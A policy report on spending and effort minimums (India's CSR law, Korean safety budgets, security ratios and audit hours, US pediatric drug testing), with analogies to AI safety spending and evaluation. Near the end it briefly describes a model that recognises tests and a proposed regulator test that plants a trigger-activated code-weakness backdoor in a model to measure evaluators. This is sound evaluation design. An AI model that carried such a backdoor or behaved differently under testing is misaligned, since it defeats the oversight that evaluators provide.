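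A covered firm must spend 2 percent of its average pre-tax profit over the previous three years. A firm that earned 100, 200 and 300 million rupees in those years would owe 4 million. Schedule VII of the Act lists the eligible causes, which include poverty, health, education, women's empowerment, sport, the arts and the environment, according to ISBInsight. Spending does not count if it is part of the firm's normal business, benefits its employees or a political party, or takes place abroad. The firm's board must set up a committee of three directors, at least one of them independent, to choose and monitor projects.

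In August 2010, the government proposed a strict requirement. Business groups objected, and within months the government was moving to a "comply or explain" rule, which Parliament enacted. A firm that spent less than 2 percent had to publish its reasons and broke the law only if it gave none. The penalty was 10,000 rupees (about $150) for the first day and 1,000 rupees for each further day. Dharmapala and Khanna looked at 53 of the largest companies in the first year and found that about a third had spent 2 percent or more. Nearly all the others explained why they had not, often saying that the rule was new or that they had not found good projects in time.

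The government later made the rule harder to avoid. Firms have faced fines for non-compliance since 2019, according to *When Private Firms Provide Public Goods* (Cramer, Gadenne and Pinardon-Touati, 2025). In 2021 the government also began requiring firms to put unspent money into a separate account and to transfer whatever remained after three years to a government fund. Firms can therefore no longer keep the money by explaining why they didn't spend it. Most research on the law covers the earlier years, when they still could.

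### How much spending rose

Total spending on these causes roughly tripled after the law took effect, according to Cramer and colleagues, who used company accounts from 2007 to 2019. It came to about 142 billion rupees ($2.3 billion) in the 2018–19 financial year. By then, firms covered by the law spent an average of 2.3 percent of their profits on these causes, while the share among other firms had barely changed. Comparing the two groups over time, Cramer and colleagues estimate that the law raised covered firms' spending by about 1 percent of profit in its first year and by nearly 1.5 percent by 2019.

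Much of the increase came from firms that had reported no spending before. Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that the law made covered firms 33 percentage points more likely to spend anything on social causes. This may overstate the change, because most firms did not have to disclose their giving before the law, and the estimate treats missing figures as zero. Some of the new givers may only have started to report what they already gave. Others may have relabelled existing activities, as some US insurers did with their overhead.

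### What happened to firms already above 2 percent

The best-known evidence that a spending minimum can lead firms already above it to spend less comes from a small group of very large companies. India's securities regulator had made the 100 largest firms report their social spending a year before the law took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable ones. Ten had already been spending at least 2 percent of their profits. Their average fell from 2.7 to 2.2 percent in the law's first year, while the average for the other 45 rose from 0.8 to 1.5 percent.

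The ten generous firms had accounted for more than half of the spending. They spent 3.4 billion rupees less than the year before, while the other 45 spent 8.5 billion more. The cuts offset about 40 percent of the other firms' increase, and total spending rose by 16 percent.

Firms with unusually high spending in one year often spend less the next, whatever the law requires. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at firms that had spent between 1 and 2 percent, which was above the group's median. If firms had been drifting back towards the middle, these firms should have cut their spending, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. Spending shares were also widely scattered in 2014, and a year later a large cluster had formed at 2 percent. This is good evidence that the law moved firms towards 2 percent from both above and below, though the sample has only 55 firms, covers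 only one year under the law and has no comparison group, since the law applied to all of them.

*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) covers a wider set of firms, from about five years before the law to about five years after it. The table shows the main figures, taken from *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023), with those for the largest companies.

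| Firms | Share of profit before the law | Share of profit after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest companies, at or above 2% in 2014 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Largest companies, below 2% in 2014 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Wider sample, above 2% before the law | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Wider sample, below 2% before the law | 0.7% | 2.2% |

The fall from 10.8 to 3.6 percent is much larger than the law's effect. High spenders that were too small to be covered also cut back sharply. Compared with them, covered firms reduced their spending by about 30 percent of its earlier level. One likely reason for the shared decline is that a firm can look generous when its profits are temporarily low, and its giving falls as a share of profit when profits recover. The 30 percent figure could be too low, since the law may have made giving less rewarding even for firms it did not cover.

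Estimates from the same project vary widely. A Columbia Business School article on an earlier draft put the voluntary givers' cut at 67 percent, and the school's later brief, *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), put it at 33 percent. The brief also says the law reduced total spending, which is almost certainly wrong, since Tantri reports an 82 percent rise and Cramer and colleagues a larger one. The brief seems to have mistaken the high spenders' cut for a fall in the total.

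The high spenders in both samples still averaged more than 2 percent after cutting back, so the legal minimum did not become a strict ceiling. Cramer and colleagues found that 19.5 percent of firms spent more than 2.5 percent on average between 2015 and 2019. But the minimum did make generosity less common among firms that had been generous, most clearly among the largest companies, whose average fell close to 2 percent.

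### The cost to shareholders

If a company's value reflects the profits investors expect, a permanent 2 percent charge on profit should lower it by about 2 percent, or by less if the spending wins customers. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, estimated a larger average drop of 4.1 percent among firms that had to spend. They compared how share prices moved around the events that led to the law for firms on either side of its thresholds.

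Dharmapala and Khanna compared firms just above and just below the profit threshold when the proposal became public in August 2010. They estimated a share-price drop of 2.6 to 3.3 percent, and attributed part of it to the cost of committees, consultants and reporting. Their evidence is weaker, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. The abstract of the journal version, published under the same title (Dharmapala and Khanna 2018), does not mention the share-price result.

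Investors expected the law to hurt some firms but not others. Dharmapala and Khanna found that the drop was mainly among firms that reported no advertising. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also found that the law lowered firm value on average, but makers of everyday consumer goods that had already given voluntarily benefited from their giving. Companies that sell directly to the public probably gain more from a good reputation, and they can pay for some of the required giving out of their advertising budgets.

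### Where the money went

Between 2015 and 2019, education received 32 percent of the money and health 17 percent, according to Cramer and colleagues, whose data cover nearly 125,000 projects. Infrastructure and the environment received about 8 percent each. This split was broadly similar to how the Indian government and charities divided their own efforts.

Cramer and colleagues also asked whether firms chose causes that suited their skills. They used software to compare official descriptions of industries with descriptions of projects, reasoning that a drug company, for example, should run a health project better than a bank would. When an industry's description was one standard deviation closer to a cause, its firms gave that cause a share about 16 percent larger. This suggests some useful specialisation, but similar wording is only indirect evidence of skill, and they did not measure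 what the projects achieved.

The distribution between regions was less encouraging. Maharashtra, which includes Mumbai, has 9 percent of India's population but received almost 30 percent of the money. Firms favoured their headquarters state, but they also favoured richer states when Cramer and colleagues left headquarters out of the calculation. Government spending was spread more evenly between richer and poorer states.

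*Beyond disclosure* assesses the quality of the spending using ratings of firms' social and environmental performance from the agency Sustainalytics. It compares the ratings of Indian companies from 2011 to 2018 with those of matched companies abroad, covering 238 firms in 32 countries. Indian firms' ratings improved after the law, on measures of results as well as policies and programmes. Among Indian firms that had spent less than 2 percent, 87 percent increased their spending, but only 29 percent reached 2 percent.

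Ratings improved only for firms that raised their spending and had independent, expert committees. The improvement was much smaller where firms sent the money to political causes or to family trusts that outsiders could not easily examine. Firms chose how seriously to comply, so those with better committees may have improved for other reasons. Ratings also don't directly measure whether the money helped the children or patients it was meant for. Some of it may not have reached them, since ProMarket notes reports that firms had laundered it.

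### Why generous firms cut back

One explanation is that giving worked as a signal. Dharmapala and Khanna offer an example in which good firms give 4 percent of their profits and the rest give nothing, so customers can tell them apart. Once the law makes everyone give 2 percent, a good firm might have to give 8 percent to stand out as clearly, and it may decide to give 2 percent like everyone else. An executive quoted by Columbia Business School similarly said that charitable giving had once built the company's reputation but was now "just about legal compliance".

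Changes in advertising support the signalling explanation. Tantri reports that the former high spenders increased their advertising by about 25 percent, which roughly matched what they had cut from social spending. They also wrote less about their good works. Their return on assets fell by about 8 percent of its earlier level, so advertising may have been a poor replacement. Dharmapala and Khanna, however, found that covered firms as a whole became less likely to advertise at all. The two results are consistent if firms treat giving and advertising as substitutes, because most covered firms had to start giving while the high spenders gave less.

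An official number can also act as an anchor. A board that once had to work out how much to give could now assume that 2 percent was the proper amount. Dharmapala and Khanna compare this with a 1993 American law that limited companies' tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million. Some companies that had paid their chief executives less then raised their salaries to that amount. The cluster of Indian firms at exactly 2 percent fits this explanation well, although the same cluster could appear if giving had lost its value as a signal.

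Tantri adds a more practical reason. Firms that wanted to give more than the required 2 percent had to keep the additional spending separate in their projects and accounts, and the paperwork may not have been worth it.

The right remedy may depend on why generous firms cut back. If they could no longer stand out, the government could publish clear comparisons of what each firm spends and achieves. If they took 2 percent to be the right amount, the government could recommend a higher level alongside the legal minimum. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy in India.

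Defenders of the law can reply that it was written for firms that gave little or nothing. Most medium-sized companies reported no social spending before it, and the government's voluntary guidelines of 2009 had made little difference. It is reasonable to accept a few generous firms giving less if thousands of others start giving something, provided that the money is about equally useful whoever spends it. That assumption is more plausible for school buildings than for research.

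An AI developer that spends more on safety than its rivals would have similar reasons to cut back under a legal minimum, especially if it uses its safety record to attract customers and staff. Suppose five developers have equal research budgets, one spends 10 percent on safety and the others spend 2 percent, and the law then requires 5 percent. If the leader cut its safety spending by 30 percent, as the covered high spenders did in India, it would still spend 7 percent, and the average for all five would rise from 3.6 to 5.4 percent. But if the leader's budget were ten times as large as each rival's, the same cut would reduce the industry's total by about a sixth. The loss could be worse than that, because the leader's researchers probably know more about safety than teams that reluctant rivals set up to satisfy the law. Publishing every developer's share would let the leader show that it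 still spends more, but India's high spenders cut back even though firms there had to report their spending. Outside reviewers would therefore probably need to judge the quality of the research as well as the amount.

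## Minimum safety budgets and audit hours in South Korea

South Korea has set minimums for protective work in three fields where outsiders find the work hard to judge. Building contracts must include a safety budget, financial firms had to meet ratios for security staff and spending, and auditors are expected to spend a set number of hours on each company's accounts. The audit rule is most like a minimum for AI evaluations because it sets how much effort outside checkers put in.

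### A safety budget in every building contract

The labour ministry introduced the construction rule in February 1988. The client puts a safety and health budget into the contract and the contractor spends it, so a contractor can't win a job by leaving safety out of its bid. The budget is a few percent of a base made up roughly of materials and direct labour. *The Current Status and Problem Analysis of the Occupational Safety and Health Expenses in Construction* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2010) describes rates that vary by five types of work and three project sizes, divided at 500 million and 5 billion won.

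A project with 6 billion won of materials, 4 billion of labour and a rate of 2 percent has a safety budget of 200 million won. If material prices rise by a fifth before the client signs, the base grows to 11.2 billion and the budget to 224 million, though the site is no more dangerous. Lee and colleagues object that the grid puts quite different kinds of work into the same type, and that the ministry never adjusted the size limits as prices rose. The crude categories seem to have hurt civil engineering most. *Operational Status of OSH Management Costs*, a study of 144 Korea Land and Housing Corporation sites, examined how far new rates for 2024 and 2025 eased a shortage of safety money on roads and site preparation compared with buildings.

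The ministry had revised the rule 22 times by 2016, according to *A Study on the Actual Condition of OSH Expenses Appropriation in the Construction Industry* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2016). But it did not raise the rates until 2014, 26 years after setting them.

### What contractors could buy

The labour ministry also controlled what the money could buy. Under the rules that its Notice 2002-15 replaced in July 2002, contractors had to spend at least the full amount on listed uses, at a pace tied to the progress of the work. They could not count anything that the project's design documents already specified. A company could spend part of the money at head office only if it had a safety department with at least three full-time staff, and could spend no more than 500 million won a year there, including anything left over from the year before.

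These details would be useful in a spending floor for AI developers. Nobody told OpenAI's safety team whether its 20 percent of compute would arrive evenly or mostly in the fourth year, and a schedule would have settled that. The exclusion for design documents makes it harder for contractors to count work they had to do anyway as safety spending. The limit on head-office spending addresses a problem also seen among American insurers, which reported overhead as quality improvement.

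Contractors worried that inspectors would treat spending outside the ministry's list of permitted items as misuse, even when it clearly served safety. They kept asking the ministry for rulings, and Lee and colleagues describe answering them as a drain on officials' time. In 2012 the ministry instead defined eight categories of spending and listed only what the money could not buy, the trade magazine *설비건설* (2012) reported. Contractors could then try a new kind of sensor without finding it on a list, but they also had more room to argue that ordinary site equipment was safety equipment.

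Small contractors may have money for safety but not know what to buy. On most projects worth between 300 million and 12 billion won, the contractor also had to take advice from a specialist accident-prevention body. Under the 2012 revision, clients and site supervisors were to check for this arrangement when they reviewed the spending.

### Whether the budget prevented accidents

Korean safety researchers have only weak evidence for their frequent claim that the budget has played a large part in reducing construction accidents. *The Effect of Occupational Safety and Health Expenses on Safety Accident Prevention in Construction* (Jeong, Lee and Kim, 2010) reports a survey in which respondents rated the budget's contribution at an average of 4.39 out of 5. The survey measured opinion, and people who work in safety have reasons to like a safety budget.

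*건설공사의 사고예방비용에 대한 효과분석(I)* (2005) came closer to a test. It surveyed 526 construction sites and used regression to estimate how accident frequency and losses varied with spending on prevention. But a dangerous site may spend more on prevention and still have more accidents, which would make the spending look useless. A careful contractor may spend more and also train its workers better, which would make the spending look more useful than it is. The almost yearly revisions show only that officials kept finding something to change, though Kim and colleagues argue they show that the budget can prevent accidents.

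Researchers could make a better comparison between projects that signed contracts shortly before the 2014 rate increase and those that signed shortly after, especially if the increase differed between types of work. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the decline in accidents since 1988 came from the safety budget and how much from better machinery, stricter inspection or richer clients.

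Jun, Lee and colleagues (2026) would replace this kind of rule with a system based on managing risk. Their policy paper on reforming workplace safety law, *한국 산업안전보건체계 개편을 위한 정책보고서*, contrasts rules about means with rules about goals. The system they propose would be closer to the planning duties in American and European AI law.

### Security ratios for financial firms

Financial regulators set minimum ratios instead of a list of purchases. Under the "5-5-7" rule, as people usually describe it, regulators expected information technology staff to make up at least 5 percent of a firm's employees, security staff at least 5 percent of the technology staff, and security at least 7 percent of the technology budget. They introduced the rule in 2011, after a long computer outage at the bank Nonghyup and the theft of customer data from the lender Hyundai Capital. It lapsed at the start of 2020.

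A firm with 1,000 employees needed 50 technology staff but only three security staff (5 percent of 50, rounded up). If its technology budget was 20 billion won, it had to spend 7 percent of that, or 1.4 billion won, on security. If the firm postponed replacing an old system and cut its technology budget to 15 billion won, its security minimum fell to 1.05 billion won, although the old system was probably easier to attack. A firm could also lower its required number of security staff by moving programmers to an outside contractor, since it would then have fewer technology staff.

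Large breaches in 2025, including those at the telecom company SK Telecom and the card issuer Lotte Card, renewed the question of how to make companies spend enough on security. The legal changes of 2026 rely mostly on penalties and personal responsibility. According to the law firm Hwawoo's *금융회사 정보보호·개인정보 규제 변화* (2026), the maximum fine for the worst privacy violations, such as repeated gross negligence within three years or harm to at least 10 million people, rose in September from 3 to 10 percent of a company's total sales. The chief executive now has final responsibility for personal data. Since October the head of security has had to be an executive, and larger firms need a security committee.

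For a company with sales of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine has risen from 30 billion to 100 billion won. To pay for itself, an extra 1.4 billion won a year of security spending now has to cut the yearly chance of the maximum fine by 1.4 percentage points, down from 4.7 points before the increase. The company can choose the cheapest way to reduce that chance, which a fixed spending ratio does not encourage it to do.

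Fines work less well against the catastrophic risks of frontier AI than against data leaks. Customers usually learn of a leak eventually, and the company normally survives to pay the fine. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer is worth, so beyond some point a larger fine would not make the developer more careful. This is a good reason to keep some requirement that applies before anything goes wrong.

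A security rule that specifies a method can become obsolete, as happened with Korea's requirement that financial firms keep internal systems separate from the internet. In May 2026 the Financial Services Commission announced in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) that it would relax the rule, after officials discussed the threat from Anthropic's Mythos model with firms' security chiefs. The regulator wanted firms to use AI to defend themselves, and the rule hindered this. A spending ratio such as 7 percent doesn't become obsolete in this way, because firms can spend the money on whatever defences are current.

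### Minimum hours for auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays the bill and investors cannot see how careful the check was. Korea tightened its audit law after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering came to light in 2015. Officials thought that one of the main causes of poor audits was that auditors spent too little time on them. The National Assembly approved the reform in September 2017, and the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants published standard audit hours in February 2019. Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, explain how the hours work:

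- The institute sorts companies into 11 groups, mainly by size and by whether their shares trade on a stock market. The smallest companies, with assets under 20 billion won, are exempt.
- A formula gives each company a number of hours, with adjustments for features such as risk and complexity.
- In the first year, the standard could not exceed 130 percent of the previous year's actual hours, or 150 percent for companies with assets above 2 trillion won.
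- It could not fall below the previous year's hours either.

If an auditor spent 1,000 hours on a medium-sized listed company in 2018 and the formula gave 1,800, the standard for 2019 was at most 1,300. If the formula gave 700, the standard was still 1,000. If an audit falls far short of the standard, the authorities can choose the company's auditor, which companies dislike, but the law sets no fine for each missing hour.

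Before the 2019 rule, from 2011 to 2014, the institute published average audit hours by industry and company size as a guideline without sanctions. Kim and Jeong report two earlier Korean studies of what followed: Park and Cho found that hours rose, most of all at companies that had been below the average, and Shin and Jeong found that hours fell every year at companies above it. Hours moved towards the published average from both sides, much as spending by India's largest companies moved towards 2 percent. The 2019 rule tied each standard to the previous year's hours, which gave auditors who worked more than the average less reason to cut back.

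### Hours, fees and the quality of accounts

Audit hours and fees both rose sharply. Asia Economy's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* gives averages from a Korean Accounting Association study that sampled 13,526 companies.

| | 2014–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per audit | 1,526.9 | 2,049.8 | +34% |
| Fee per audit, in million won | 115.58 | 190.71 | +65% |
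| Fee per hour, in won | 78,900 | 94,000 | +19% |

Fees rose almost twice as fast as hours because auditors also charged more per hour. Some of the increase came from inflation and other parts of the reform, including full audits of internal controls at the largest companies.

It is harder to tell whether the audits got better. Researchers usually look at accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash. Accruals depend on managers' judgements, such as when to count a sale or how much value a factory has lost, and managers can use these judgements to make the reported results look better. A statistical model predicts a company's accruals from its sales growth and the value of its plant and equipment. The difference between actual and predicted accruals is called discretionary accruals, and a large one suggests that managers may have manipulated the accounts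 and the auditor let them.

Kim and Jeong used 3,928 yearly company reports to compare listed companies in the same market in 2018, the last year before the rule, and 2019. Discretionary accruals averaged 7.7 percent of assets. After allowing for size, debt, profitability and industry, they were 1.1 percentage points lower in 2019, a reduction of about a seventh. But every company came under the reform at about the same time, so the study has no control group, and anything else that changed in 2019 could explain the result.

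In the paper's sample table, discretionary accruals shrank at 952 of the 1,936 companies with data for both years and grew at 984. The average improved even though slightly more than half of the companies got worse, presumably because some of the improvements were very large. Some of those large improvements probably came from companies returning to normal after an unusual year, as with India's high spenders.

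Kim and Jeong then tested whether more hours brought more improvement, but only among the 952 companies that had improved. This sample favours the rule because it leaves out companies where auditors worked longer and the accounts got worse. Hours at the 952 companies rose by 14 percent on average. Even in this sample, the estimated effect of that rise is about 0.6 percentage points of assets, less than a tenth of the average improvement of 8.5 points.

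The timing of the work seems to have mattered. Extra hours had a clear benefit where auditors moved more of their time into quarterly and half-yearly reviews, but elsewhere the benefit was too weak to distinguish from chance. Audit firms are busiest at year end, when a tired team may add hours without finding much. Extra hours did no more good where directors or registered accountants did a larger share of the work. Kim and Jeong suggest that firms staffed the extra hours with senior people who had recently done other kinds of work. A sudden increase in required hours can create a shortage of auditors who can use those hours well.

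The Accounting Association's results are mixed too. The link between longer audits and smaller discretionary accruals became stronger after 2019. But longer audits had also been more likely to lead to large corrections to a company's draft accounts, and that link weakened. The association took the weaker link as a sign that extra hours were bringing smaller gains. Companies may also have prepared better drafts because they expected a stricter audit, in which case fewer corrections would be an improvement.

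There is stronger evidence that audit time matters in general. Kim and Jeong say that Korea and Greece are the only countries that disclose audit hours, and they cite a study by Caramanis and Lennox of Greek audits from 1994 to 2002. It found that companies whose auditors spent less time were more likely to inflate their reported profits. This makes it plausible that very short audits are bad audits, but it is weaker evidence for the value of adding a third to audits of ordinary length.

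### The loss of a signal

Fixed hours may also have made it harder for investors to tell good audits from bad ones. Kim and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship between Partner Audit Hours and Cost of Equity*, studied large listed companies with a Big Four auditor from 2014 to 2020. When partners, who are responsible for the audit, did a larger share of the work, investors demanded a lower return on the company's shares, presumably because they trusted the accounts more. From 2019 the relationship was no longer detectable. Kim and Lee think this is because auditors had less freedom to decide how much partners worked, so the partners' share of the work told investors less about the audit.

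India's generous companies may have cut their giving for a similar reason, but the Korean evidence is weaker. It covers only two years under the rule, and the pandemic began in the second. Two years of data may also be too few to detect a relationship that still exists.

### Auditors against their clients

The institute says it set the hours to improve audits and protect investors. Korean companies accept that longer audits tend to go with better accounts but argue that nobody has shown that the rule caused the improvement. They also complain that auditors treat the hours as a minimum when they should be a reference figure, and that companies and auditors now argue over how many hours are needed. The Accounting Association partly agrees. It wants the rules to state clearly that the hours are guidelines and to require auditors to document the basis for the hours they plan.

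Jeong Do-jin, a business professor at Chung-Ang University, told Asia Economy that the system should have an end date because audit firms guaranteed minimum hours have no reason to compete on quality. This objection would be strong if clients could see audit quality and wanted it, but a company with something to hide may prefer a lenient auditor, and an honest one may choose the cheapest if all audits look alike. Without a minimum, firms would then compete by spending less time. The case for fixed hours is therefore strongest where quality is hardest to see, although it is also hardest to show there that the hours are working.

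The companies have a stronger complaint about who sets the required hours. The institute represents the accountants who earn fees from the hours it prescribes, and those fees have risen by 65 percent. A committee reviews its proposals, and the law requires a review every three years. Even so, a similar arrangement would look bad in AI safety, where a trade body for evaluators would decide how much evaluation every developer had to buy.

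The institute has gradually made the formula more flexible. In 2022 it allowed each company's circumstances to carry more weight and dropped the automatic addition for auditing internal controls, according to Park, in *Hangonghoe Announces Revision of Standard Audit Hours*. For the three years from 2025, companies with good governance or auditors that use digital tools can qualify for fewer hours, as Asia Economy's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology* reported. The allowance for digital tools corrects a flaw in counting hours, which gives auditors no reason to use software that can check every invoice overnight.

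The formula still matches actual audit hours poorly. *Assessing the Appropriateness of the Standard Audit Hour Model* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors generally spend more than the standard on listed companies and less on unlisted ones. The minimum therefore changes little for many listed companies today, though it may have helped to raise their hours earlier. When Choi and colleagues recalculated the table from actual hours, the new table gave large and listed companies more time than the institute prescribes. This method is limited because the hours auditors actually work don't show how many a good audit requires. The EU code's definition of best practice has the same weakness.

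### Minimum effort for AI evaluators

The economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality in 1981 as the combined chance that an auditor discovers a problem and reports it. Kim and Jeong start from this definition, which suits AI evaluations well. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has a 40 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model and would report half of what it finds, because it wants the developer's business next year. The public then learns of the flaw 20 percent of the time. If a minimum number of hours raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the figure rises to 25 percent. If the state chooses and pays the evaluator instead, and it reports nine findings in ten, the figure rises to 36 percent without extra testing. This example illustrates why fixed hours are a poor substitute for independence, though making both changes would raise the figure to 45 percent.

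Unlike independence, a minimum still stops a developer from buying an evaluation too short to find anything, and it gives evaluators a reason to refuse rushed deadlines. The EU code's example of 20 business days serves this purpose, but it measures elapsed time rather than work. Over 20 eight-hour days, one person works 160 hours and a team of ten works 1,600. A useful minimum would have to specify the team's size and skills as well. The Korean results also suggest spreading the time over a model's development, since extra audit hours helped most in the reviews that auditors did during the year.

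Hours of human work may soon be the wrong unit for measuring audits. An evaluator with good software can run a model thousands of times overnight, and most of the skilled work lies in designing the test and reading the results. For rare behaviour, a minimum number of runs would be easier to justify than a minimum number of days, though neither would help with a model that recognises tests.

AI regulators can directly test how often evaluators find a known problem, which Korean audit regulators mostly cannot do. A government laboratory could train a dangerous habit into a model, such as inserting a weakness into software when a certain customer's name appears, and give the model to several teams of evaluators without telling them what to look for. If teams that worked for ten days found the habit as often as teams that worked for 40, the regulator would have a reason to set the minimum at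 ten days. If only one team found it, the regulator could study what that team did differently before requiring more hours from the others.

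## Required testing of children's medicines and industrial chemicals

Korea fixed how much a company had to spend on site safety or how long auditors had to work. Laws on medicines and chemicals instead specify which tests companies must run and leave the cost to the company. Governments have also tried voluntary testing or rewards for testing in both fields, which allows a rough comparison with required testing. Judging any of these approaches takes separate evidence on whether companies ran the tests, how well they ran them, and whether anyone acted on the results.

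### Why companies rarely tested medicines on children

Children get many of the same illnesses as adults, and doctors often have to give them medicines that companies tested only on adults. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before 1997 more than 80 percent of approved drugs in the United States had no information about children on their labels, the official instructions for prescribers. Without a tested dose, doctors may give a child too much of a drug or too little for it to work.

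Companies had little reason to test drugs in children. Doctors could already prescribe an adult drug to a child, so a trial might add few sales. Trials in children are also hard to run because few children have any given disease, their bodies handle drugs differently as they grow, and the youngest may need a liquid instead of a tablet.

In 1994 the FDA required manufacturers to review their existing evidence on use in children and update their labels where that evidence was good enough, without running new trials. According to FDA's *Regulations Requiring Manufacturers to Assess the Safety and Effectiveness of New Drugs* (1998), companies proposed changes for about 430 of the thousands of products on sale, and roughly three-quarters of the proposals added little. More than half only asked to add a sentence saying that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established". About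 65 gave adequate information for every relevant age group. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this kind of minimal compliance from firms that expect to gain nothing by acting on what they find.

Manufacturers' promises to study drugs in children after approval also led to little labeling information. Of seven drugs approved in 1991 with such a promise, only one had children's information on its label by 1998.

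### A reward, then a requirement

In 1997 Congress created a reward for companies that test their drugs in children. The FDA sends a company a written request describing the studies it wants. The company may refuse. If it completes the studies as requested, the FDA adds six months to the drug's remaining patent or other protection from competition, which delays cheaper generic copies. The extension applies to adult sales too, and the company earns it even if the drug turns out not to work in children. Congress renewed the reward in 2002 through the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act.

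The FDA expected the reward to leave gaps. Companies would choose their best-selling drugs, avoid newborns because their trials cost more, and gain nothing by studying drugs whose patents had expired. In December 1998 the agency therefore required studies in children for many new products. A federal court struck down the rule in October 2002 because the FDA had exceeded its powers (Karst, 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). A year later, Congress gave the FDA the power to require these studies through the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

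Both laws have been in effect ever since. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA’s Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* notes that Congress asked in 2007 why it should pay for studies that the FDA could require. Part of the answer is that the laws cover different drugs.

| | Reward | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Those with protection left to extend | Those with a new ingredient, use, form, dosing schedule or route into the body |
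| Uses in children | Any that the FDA requests | Only the use that the FDA is approving |
| Drugs for rare diseases | Included | Exempt, except some cancer drugs since 2020 |
| If the company does nothing | No reward | A public letter and, since 2026, possible penalties |
| Label changes, 1998–2024 | 261 | 838 |

The label counts come from FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025), which attributes another 132 changes to both laws together. The remaining 82 of the 1,313 came from the 1998 rule and a public programme that studies older drugs.

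### How much testing each law produced

The reward worked quickly. Companies ran more than 250 children's studies on 125 products in the years after the 1997 law, compared with 11 in the seven years before it, according to Scrip's *Pediatric labeling milestone*. The compulsory rule, in force for part of that time, may have prompted some of the studies, but an increase this large would be hard to explain without the reward.

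The reward's role then shrank. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) found that the testing requirement had produced most label changes since 2005. By then the FDA had already requested studies of many of the obvious older drugs, and others had lost the protection that made the reward worth having.

Companies accepted 92 of the 96 requests that the FDA issued between mid-2015 and mid-2020, according to FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress. The Institute of Medicine found that about 80 percent of requests up to 2011 began as a company's proposal. The FDA thinks the figures suggest that it requests studies companies are willing to do. The acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to requests about drugs they never proposed.

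A change to the requirement for cancer drugs gives better evidence of what a mandate adds. Children rarely get the cancers that most adult cancer drugs treat, so the FDA used to waive the studies, and many of these drugs were already exempt because they treated rare diseases. Since August 2020, companies have had to study new adult cancer drugs in children if the drugs act on a molecular target that matters in a childhood cancer. Over the next five years, companies agreed to plans for 73 such studies, and the FDA calculates that 59 of them would previously have been exempted or waived. The reward had been available for most of these drugs too, but it left the decision to the company. These figures count planned studies, and companies have often finished required studies late.

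### Waivers, deferrals and missed deadlines

The FDA can waive the requirement if a drug offers children no meaningful benefit over existing treatments and is unlikely to be used by a substantial number of them, which the agency has taken to mean 50,000. It can also defer studies in children until after it approves the drug for adults, either because children should not take an experimental drug before adults have tried it or because waiting for the studies would keep a useful drug from adults.

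Both exceptions make sense, but companies use them heavily. Congress's audit agency, GAO, found in 2011 that the FDA had granted most of the waivers and deferrals that companies requested. Of 38 plans for new cancer drugs agreed between August 2019 and March 2021, 17 included a full waiver based on how the drug worked.

Deferral has been the more harmful exception, because companies often finish the deferred studies late. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed every new drug approved from 2011 to 2023 with a children's study still to do. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed 54 (24 percent) by the original deadline and 122 (55 percent) in total. The FDA extended the deadline for more than half, by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies had finished about 60 percent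 of the studies, when 92 percent were due.

The FDA's own figures are more favorable. Its *Pediatric Study Progress* counts 822 studies due by the end of 2024 and reports that companies completed 481 of them, or 59 percent, on time. The difference is probably due mainly to extensions, since McGonigle and colleagues used the original deadlines. The FDA's count also excludes studies the agency cancelled before they were due, and it includes older drugs and new uses of existing ones.

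Deferral itself may cause some of the delay. Once a drug is on sale, parents can get it from a doctor and have less reason to enroll their child in a trial where the child might get a placebo. Companies studying similar drugs also compete for the same small group of children. McGonigle and colleagues could not tell how much each problem mattered, because the FDA publishes only vague reasons for extensions, such as trouble with "study participants, sites, and/or management".

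Weak enforcement let companies delay required pediatric studies with little penalty. Until 2026 the FDA could publish a noncompliance letter, and could in principle go to court or have the drug seized, but it could not fine the company. Seizing a drug would have harmed the adults who depended on it. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, examined 137 required studies of drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five fell behind schedule, and the FDA sent letters about nine. Seven of those nine were still unfinished a median of about four years later.

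Congress changed this in February 2026. A company that shows "a lack of due diligence" now faces the ordinary penalties of drug law, including fines, but the FDA must first send a letter and consider the company's reply. It is too early to know whether companies will work faster.

Karst, a lawyer who has followed these rules for decades, objects that the duty ignores a drug's success, so an expensive study can make a profitable drug worthless. He adds that a company might avoid the requirement, which does not cover generic drugs, by seeking approval for a generic copy of its own product and then withdrawing the original. Karst knows of no company that has done this, and a company that tried would need new data to support the copy.

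### What the studies were worth

At first, companies could earn the reward for studies whose results doctors might never see. The Institute of Medicine found 14 drugs that earned the extra protection without any change to their labels. One company studied the antifungal drug fluconazole for scalp ringworm in children and found it worked no better than an older drug, but the label did not mention the result. Since 2007 the law has required labels to include what the studies found, good or bad.

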